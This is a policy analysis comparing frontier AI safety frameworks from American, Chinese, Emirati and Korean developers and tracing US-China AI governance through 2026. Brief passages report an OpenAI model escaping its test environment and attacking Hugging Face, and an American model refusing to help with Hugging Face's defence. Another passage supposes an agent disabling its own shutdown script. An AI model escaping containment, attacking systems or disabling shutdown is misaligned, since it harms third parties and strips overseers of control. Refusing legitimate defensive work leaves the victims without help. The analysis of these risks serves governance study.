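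Anthropic promised more in the first version of its policy, from 2023, which committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its current promise depends on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also aims to follow the industry recommendations when it is confident that other leading developers are doing so. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

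A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. On 10 November the company said in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is hard to tell whether the policy required the pause, because the duty to delay depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its rivals.

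OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has firmer wording. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold. Read literally, the framework requires a fuller halt than this, though OpenAI could argue that it was specifying the missing safeguards in the meantime.

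The rewrite seems to be moving towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI wanted such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but was still working on the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards from research through internal use to release. No replacement for the 2025 framework is known to have appeared.

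Google DeepMind's framework, in the September 2025 version that METR compared, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate.

A regulator might enforce other documents instead of these three texts. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. Both companies can therefore revise their best-known frameworks more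 freely than the mention of a law might suggest.

### Eight documents side by side

The first table covers what each document is about and when it would stop a developer.

| Document | Risks covered | Thresholds | When testing happens | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA commitments | Product reliability, data, infrastructure, some work on agents | None; each company sets its own baseline | Before each release or update | None |
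| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Cyber offence, biological and chemical, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow and red lines | Before release, then monitoring | Suspend development, deployment or both at a red line |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Model flaws, misuse, agents, robots, social effects, loss of control | None; grades by setting, intelligence and scale | Across the life cycle | None |
| G42 framework | Biological, cyber | One level for each | Benchmarks, then deeper tests if needed | Restrict deployment, or pause capability work if security falls short |
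| Naver 2.0 | Threats to life, economic loss, discrimination | None for capabilities | Before and after launch, depending on the service | None stated |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Chemical and biological, sabotage by AI, automated research | Four | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis for much stronger models | Depend largely on rivals |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | High and Critical for each | Before each covered deployment | No release at High without safeguards; halt development at Critical |
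| Google DeepMind 3 | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Critical capability levels | Often enough to give early warning | No release until an internal body accepts the safety case |

The second covers how outsiders could hold the developer to it.

| Document | Security of model weights | Outside review | Public reporting | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA commitments | None | None | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | None |
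| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Recommended | Recommended for the strongest open models | No company owes any | None |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | General security measures | Drafters favour third-party checks | None required | Guidance that regulators can use to judge companies |
| G42 framework | Four levels | Annual, but none published | Regular transparency reports | None |
| Naver 2.0 | None stated | None stated | No duty to publish results | None; Korea's AI law applies separately |
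| Anthropic 3.4 | Current protections kept or improved | Required for some reports on the most capable models; yearly check on procedure | Redacted risk reports | Voluntary, beside separate legal documents |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Required from High | Where OpenAI judges it useful and feasible | Test results for major releases | Voluntary, beside a separate legal document |
| Google DeepMind 3 | Scaled to capability | At the company's discretion | Reports with major models | Company subject to California's law |

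Outside review is weak almost everywhere. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. This requirement is better designed than anything in the Asian or Emirati documents, but it applies to few reports.

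OpenAI's and G42's positions on review are more similar than the companies' reputations suggest. G42 promises an annual review but has not published one. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it. In practice, OpenAI has used outside testers, and the public knows far more about its models as a result. But someone who read only the two frameworks would probably think G42 had made the stronger commitment.

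### One dangerous model, eight documents

Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial with 40 people whose only biology training is an introductory course. Of the 20 who use its new model, 12 draft a workable plan for making and spreading a known pathogen, compared with two of the 20 who don't. The developer had planned to launch the model as a public chatbot next month and publish the weights soon afterwards.

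The AIIA commitments do not require the trial. A developer can go ahead with both releases if it has a safety team, red-teams the model, discloses its potential risks and takes appropriate measures when it publishes the weights.

Under TC260's framework, the developer would grade the risk and choose countermeasures from its list. A public chatbot isn't a particularly sensitive setting, but this model is highly capable and would have many users, so the risk should get a fairly high grade. The framework doesn't ban release at any grade, and China's compulsory filing tests might not catch the problem either.

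The Shanghai framework's yellow lines describe threat scenarios, such as a novice using a public chatbot that supplies the skill they lack. The framework recommends that the developer of such a model check who its users are, restrict what the model will answer and control where people use it. The developer should not publish the weights, because nobody can apply these controls to downloaded copies. If it concludes that the model has crossed a red line, it should also suspend the launch. No company has bound itself to these recommendations.

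Under G42's framework, the result probably crosses the biological threshold, though G42 could argue that a workable plan is not yet a weapon. If it does cross the threshold, G42 would need safeguards that withstand a determined user, and its security rules would prevent it from publishing the weights. If the safeguards fell short, G42 would have to restrict deployment, though that might only mean limiting it to selected customers.

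Under version 2.0 of its framework, Naver would class the problem as a threat to the lives of the wider public and would have to put suitable safety measures in place before launch. The framework does not mention biological weapons or name a result that would keep the service off the market. Naver's board would decide by unpublished standards.

Under Anthropic's policy, the model would cross the threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic would keep or improve the protections it already applies to such models: classifiers that block dangerous answers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Anthropic expects these protections to be enough but doesn't guarantee it. The policy does not explicitly forbid the launch if they aren't, but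 the safety officer has to approve it, and Anthropic has to say in its reports if it thinks the absolute risk is significant.

This matches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework almost word for word. OpenAI may not launch until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, and it must tighten security during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI would need a separate assessment before publishing the weights, including tests of what the model can do after outsiders train it further. The main gap is a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this adds no meaningful risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

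Under its framework, Google DeepMind would compare the result with its critical capability level for weapons. If the model reached that level, an internal body would have to accept the safety case before a general launch. The level depends on the harm the company expects, so a trial of 40 novices would not be enough by itself to show whether the model had reached it.

A few of these differences come from the definition of a novice. G42's novice has only introductory biology, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers people with a science degree. A model that could help a graduate but not a beginner would cross Anthropic's threshold first. If 12 out of 20 beginners can already do the work, G42's threshold probably comes too late to give much warning.

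If G42 kept the model for its own staff, it would apply its security rules but not its deployment safeguards. OpenAI's framework has the same weakness for biological risks, because it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. A malicious employee at either company could therefore misuse the model. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry address malicious insiders, but only at the automated research threshold.

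OpenAI or G42 would respond most strictly to this trial, and the Shanghai framework would be nearly as strict if any company adopted it. The AIIA commitments, TC260's framework and Naver's current version would allow the launch. Anthropic's policy is hard to rank because the company's existing protections would probably stop most novices, but its written duty to hold a model back is weaker than it was in 2023.

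### How graders score the frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of published frameworks. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which are based on established risk management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with quotations, a reason and a suggestion for improvement.

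The scores were low, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent, Cohere of Canada lowest at 8, and a median of 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Dimension | Median | Best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

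G42's third place puts it ahead of at least seven of the nine American companies, and Naver did better than Cohere.

Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive responsible for risk, because it describes the role in detail. G42, Microsoft and Cohere each scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar, and the median score was zero. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

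SaferAI graded whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a long document that nobody follows could score well. A low score does not mean that a company is careless, because a developer with excellent unpublished procedures would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices SaferAI looked for.

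The scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic before the February 2026 rewrite and Naver before version 2.0. Naver's score would probably fall now, because the company has dropped its rules on loss of control and its clearest condition for withholding a model. Anthropic's could rise or fall, because the rewrite weakened the promise to pause but added regular risk reports and outside review.

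SaferAI also criticized companies for weakening their commitments without recording or justifying the change. Anthropic does better than Naver on this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to its policy, including the thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. Naver explained why it moved from models to services, but not why it dropped loss of control.

METR's comparison of the same twelve companies gives no grades. Naver and two North American companies lack capability thresholds. G42 has all nine of METR's elements, so at least three of the four companies that give no conditions for halting development are North American, as are at least four of the five that don't promise to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

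METR's comparison did not cover the Chinese texts, but its nine elements can be applied to them. The AIIA commitments, a state-guided industry pledge, clearly contain two of the nine, a testing schedule and someone accountable, and part of a third, safeguards for deployment. The Shanghai framework, from a research institute, has at least four: thresholds, safeguards, conditions for halting release, and conditions for halting development. The two documents differ more from each other than most pairs of American companies' frameworks do.

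### Are the non-Western texts weaker copies?

Some of the non-Western documents are partly copied. The AIIA text closely follows the Seoul wording, the Shanghai researchers built openly on Anthropic's early policy, and two Western organisations advised G42. But borrowing methods is normal in safety work, and OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that it took ideas from Anthropic and Meta.

The criticism that these documents are weak fits the AIIA commitments and Naver's version 2.0, at least for severe risks, but it fits the others less well. G42 promises to pause capability work if it cannot secure a dangerous model, whatever its competitors do, and Anthropic no longer makes an equivalent promise. The Shanghai framework has red lines for large-scale manipulation, a subject that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the company's definition of severe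 harm. OpenAI covers manipulation again in the document it wrote for regulators, where it calls its approach exploratory.

There is no public record of a company acting on the G42 or Shanghai documents against its own interests. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August after it thought a model might be past a threshold, and Anthropic paused releases in November. Those decisions are better evidence than anything in the tables. However, both companies have models powerful enough to require such decisions, and G42's probably are not.

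China's national framework (TC260) is much broader than the three American frameworks. It covers disruption to employment and social structures, faulty robots, poisoned data and dependence on foreign chips, and the American frameworks set no thresholds for any of these. Readers who think job losses are a more likely harm than engineered pathogens could reasonably prefer it. But it is guidance for the whole economy, so NIST's voluntary risk management framework would be a fairer American counterpart. Anthropic addresses less extreme harms in its usage policy and its research on social effects, so their absence from the Responsible Scaling Policy does not show that the company ignores them.

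### Differences within the American group

The three leading American companies disagree about which risks need thresholds and where to set them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy has none, although its models are among the best at hacking. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for "Critical" is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These measures are not identical, but Anthropic would have to respond to a smaller acceleration than OpenAI would under that test.

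The consequences of reaching each company's threshold also differ. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards. Anthropic must strengthen its security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish reports, but it need not halt development unless the clauses about competitors apply. This difference is at least as large as the one between OpenAI and G42 on biological weapons.

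Among companies that have published a framework, nationality is a poor guide to its contents. The gap between countries is wide, however, in whether companies have published one at all. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments from North America and Europe have frameworks, while most from Asia do not. DeepSeek, which never signed, narrows the gap a little with its December policy.

The two groups also differ in legal enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The amount is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic, but a court could one day examine whether either company followed its framework. No court or regulator has an equivalent power over G42's thresholds or the AIIA commitments.

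## Why developers adopt these commitments, and whether norms are converging

When no law requires a company to adopt safety commitments, its reasons for adopting them affect how long they will last. A company that signed to please a summit's host has little reason to continue after the summit, while one that signed to reassure foreign customers will keep its commitments as long as those customers care about them.

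### Markets, chips and investors

If companies adopt safety commitments to win business abroad, those with the most foreign business should make the strongest ones. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth, and that some companies resist state investment because state ownership can hurt them overseas. Yet Moonshot, China's strongest open-weight developer, signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments. Investors don't seem to demand caution either, since Zhipu's shares jumped when it released GLM-5.2's weights.

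Chinese companies also want Washington to remove them from its sanctions and export control lists. Graylin heard that request in Shanghai more often than any other, and Alibaba and Tencent are both lobbying against their listings. Tencent later published China's fullest system card, which fits this motive, but Alibaba had published no framework by June 2026 despite having the same grievance.

Safety work has not reliably earned American goodwill. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. As AI Frontiers notes, the academy belongs to CnAISDA, the safety consortium that China had launched a month earlier. G42 signed safety commitments in Seoul a month after Microsoft invested in it, which suggests a link between safety work and American support. But Washington approved just as many chips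 for the Saudi company Humain, which has no safety framework.

### Summits and home governments

Signatures clustered around summits, the host's companies were prominent, and interest faded afterwards, as would be expected if summit diplomacy were the main cause. Naver and Samsung signed in Seoul, four Indian developers signed in New Delhi, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the Paris summit opened. Only two of the seven Seoul signatories from China, the Gulf and South Korea then published a framework. The AIIA commitments fit this pattern less well because they came out on Christmas Eve, when no summit was under way, though the Paris summit was only seven weeks away.

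A company that mainly wanted to please its government or prepare for new rules would sign texts that officials helped write, and would change course when official priorities changed. These motives explain the Chinese texts best. Seventeen companies signed the AIIA commitments, which a state think tank drafted, while only three signed the Seoul text. DeepSeek, which Graylin describes as now partly state-owned, published its risk policy within weeks of Beijing's announcement of AI legislation. Naver also rewrote its framework after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect.

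But Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments while its government was staying out of the new network of safety institutes. And no Chinese rule required DeepSeek to plan for biological weapons or loss of control, although TC260's guidance covered both.

### Experts, real concern and cheap reputation

If commitments spread through expert networks instead, foreign ideas would arrive first at institutions whose staff know foreign researchers, and the texts would borrow openly. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe this happening among Chinese research bodies in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. A small group of scientists began raising concerns in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts then took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit and joined a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made the subject more respectable in China.

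Experts have clearly influenced what the frameworks say. The Shanghai framework borrows from Anthropic, and G42 took advice from METR and SaferAI. Experts have had less influence on whether companies adopt a framework. Zhipu, for example, grew out of Tsinghua University, the centre of China's safety network, but still has no framework.

Companies that are really concerned about severe risks can be expected to spend money on them voluntarily and to accept losses. DeepSeek paid for an assessment of loss of control. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the open letter on superintelligence, and his colleague Tang Jie has said that recursive self-improvement will need international cooperation to keep the world safe, according to Thorbecke.

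Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company that expects to build AI that can do human work has less reason to fear losing control of it than one that expects to build superhuman AI.

If companies sign commitments to gain a good reputation with little effort, fewer should sign as the demands rise. The Chinese signatures fit this pattern, since many more companies signed the undemanding AIIA text than the Seoul text. This explanation is weaker for Moonshot, which passed up a commitment that would have demanded little of it and later reduced its own model's hacking ability. But Moonshot publicised the reduction, so it may have wanted credit for it.

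Summits and easy reputational gains probably explain most of the signing, and the Chinese government's wishes explain most of the content of the Chinese texts. The more serious steps of late 2026 are harder to explain because, within a few months, models had become much better at hacking, foreign governments were watching, and legislation was on the way. Any of these could have prompted Moonshot, Tencent or DeepSeek to act.

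### Three kinds of convergence

Norms can converge in wording, in procedures, or in what companies do when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. Companies can copy wording quickly, but a working test programme takes staff and months to build, and holding back a product loses sales.

| Kind | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The AIIA text follows the Seoul text; TC260 and DeepSeek both cover loss of control | Naver dropped loss of control in 2026 |
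| Procedures | G42's thresholds, DeepSeek's release tiers, Tencent's independent testers | No framework from the three Chinese Seoul signatories; no published outside review at G42 |
| Costly conduct | Moonshot's cuts to hacking ability, Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3's weights | The costs were small, and no Chinese, Emirati or Korean company has publicly paused training over safety |

### The case for convergence

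Singer made an early case for convergence in a January 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment. He found that the AIIA and Seoul commitments sometimes used identical language, and that most companies building powerful models had signed at least one of them. He also saw the AIIA commitments as a familiar Chinese step towards an international norm. In 2023, for example, Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration. Ideas last longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so creating a domestic version may be a way of adopting the international norm.

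Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris and publish frameworks, which could provide "temporary scaffolding" until governments reached an agreement. Two signed, but neither published a framework. So far, his argument has held up for the wording of commitments but not for the procedures he most wanted to see.

The evidence from late 2026 is better. In a column on 1 December, Thorbecke argued that leading Chinese companies are "getting more serious" about safety, citing recent steps by Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. DeepSeek's risk policy came out two days later. Four of the five never signed the Seoul commitments, so some of the practices are spreading without the pledge. Alibaba's closed model is her weakest example because it has an obvious commercial explanation.

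Official language has changed too. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, reports that the meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen at the 2026 World AI Conference. A leading safety researcher joked to him there that Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, another co-author, points out that Xi divided AI risks into those internal and those external to AI systems, which roughly matches the Western distinction between misalignment and misuse.

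Singer, Elmgren and Guest conclude from the example of CnAISDA that ideas about AI safety can spread through local institutions that adapt them to national politics, whereas many proposals for reducing shared AI risks depend on a treaty. Spread of this kind would explain why Chinese documents resemble American ones without any agreement between the two governments.

### The case against

All of the Chinese company texts are voluntary. If developers adopt them because officials approve, their behaviour depends on official priorities, which could shift back towards speed. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of its main development strategies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). American companies' commitments are not necessarily more stable, since those companies weakened their promises to pause without any order from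 Washington.

The two countries also use the same words to mean different things. Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean content security. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Anthropic and the Cyberspace Administration of China would both want to know if an agent disabled its own shutdown script, whatever each means by human control. But only the Cyberspace Administration would call it a safety failure if a chatbot accurately described the Tiananmen protests. Thorbecke similarly argues that the Chinese Communist Party is obsessed with control and so has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its power, even while its officials dismiss existential risk as American fearmongering.

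Graylin is less hopeful about cooperation on loss of control, and thinks such proposals are unlikely to win support in Beijing. He sees better prospects for joint work against people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. TC260's latest framework somewhat weakens his view, because it includes passages on AI that evades shutdown. His conversations with developers support it, since they hardly plan for loss of control at all.

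Beijing's reaction to an American proposal in September 2026 is often cited as evidence that the two sides are far apart. In an essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, and he continued to support export controls on advanced chips. In response, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told reporters that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies.

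Any government would find it hard to accept a proposal to slow down that also promised to keep it behind, so the refusal shows little about how Beijing views the risks. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground than people assume, because TC260's framework, published the same month, covers many of the same dangers. Amodei was not speaking for Washington either, as Trump had recently called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax".

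### China's own channels: CnAISDA and WAICO

China takes part in international discussions of AI safety through the United Nations and two newer bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) deals with frontier risks and talks mainly to experts from other countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that mostly offers developing countries training and access to AI.

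CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to Singer and colleagues, the government chose a network to avoid picking a winner among rival institutions. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, give CnAISDA influence that a new office would lack.

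The network's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. But in 2025 the network had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own, according to AI Frontiers, and no role in testing models before release. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Backing it was still a change, since China usually prefers to work through the United Nations.

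Triolo saw progress by July 2026, with members of the network dividing up the work. Shanghai AI Laboratory was building tools for testing frontier models, while groups at Tsinghua and in Beijing worked on which risks to test for and how to govern them. But the laboratory also builds models itself, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release. The institutional gap between China and Britain or the United States has narrowed since 2025, but the network still lacks the authority to use the new tools.

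WAICO has more formal standing. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. The founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Russia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

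Some observers see WAICO as a rival to the United Nations, designed to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN produces anything binding. Others see it as a supplement, because its programme of training and access to computing power closely matches a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed. Graylin thinks Beijing intends WAICO as a rival but that in practice it works as a supplement, and he recommends that Western countries take part as observers. Chatham House thinks cheap and capable Chinese open-weight models make countries more willing to listen to Beijing's ideas about rules.

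WAICO has announced nothing about capability thresholds or pre-release tests, and its members' priorities may keep it that way. For most of them, the lack of good AI is a more immediate problem than its dangers. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva that month, drew more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building capacity above it.

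### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In May they discussed guardrails in Beijing, but neither side signed anything. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that Trump, when asked what kind, answered, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought China had a real incentive to support shared practices on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication, but also expected Beijing to speed up its use of agents because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

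At the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". Two days later, China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but insisted that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

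Neither side has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. That summer, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its defence after an American proprietary model refused to help. If the target had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had to decide whether to warn Beijing that an American laboratory had lost control of a model, and how much to disclose.

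Speakers at the Shanghai conference suggested borrowing from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Under the proposal, the two countries would keep their own laws but agree on definitions of an incident, a form for reporting it and a threshold for acting on it. Graylin considers this the most practical idea he heard.

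The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Bessent gave the most specific account of the outcome, saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that humans should always be involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was more general. It reported that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of the military. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails"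 were needed, but gave no details. At the same summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding extends an earlier agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement covers what DeepSeek or OpenAI must test before releasing a model, so even full compliance would not change company frameworks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

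### American practice is moving too

American practice is itself changing, though the debate about convergence often treats it as a fixed point that China is either approaching or not. American companies wrote their first frameworks when no law required them, but government now plays a larger role. California has made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and New York's RAISE Act aligned that state with California, according to a later commentary co-written by Singer. In June 2026 an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend its two leading models. Triolo reports that Anthropic's Mythos model and the Hugging Face attack have intensified the American debate about whether anyone should control frontier releases.

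Beijing and Washington now both see export controls as a tool for governing models as well as chips. Beijing's October draft would require licences for some AI technology. In August, when such controls were only a possibility, Graylin noted that Beijing would be copying the US restrictions it condemns. The two governments' methods still differ. Chinese developers file their public services with a regulator under published rules before launch, while the American directive applied to models that Anthropic had already released.

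A larger role for the state does not necessarily mean stricter safety standards. Officials who worry about which foreigners can use a model may pay little attention to whether its developer can control it. The two countries could become more alike because both rely on government discretion and flexible company promises. That would be far from the industry consensus Singer hoped for.

The American companies also face pressure from their own staff. Thorbecke reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.
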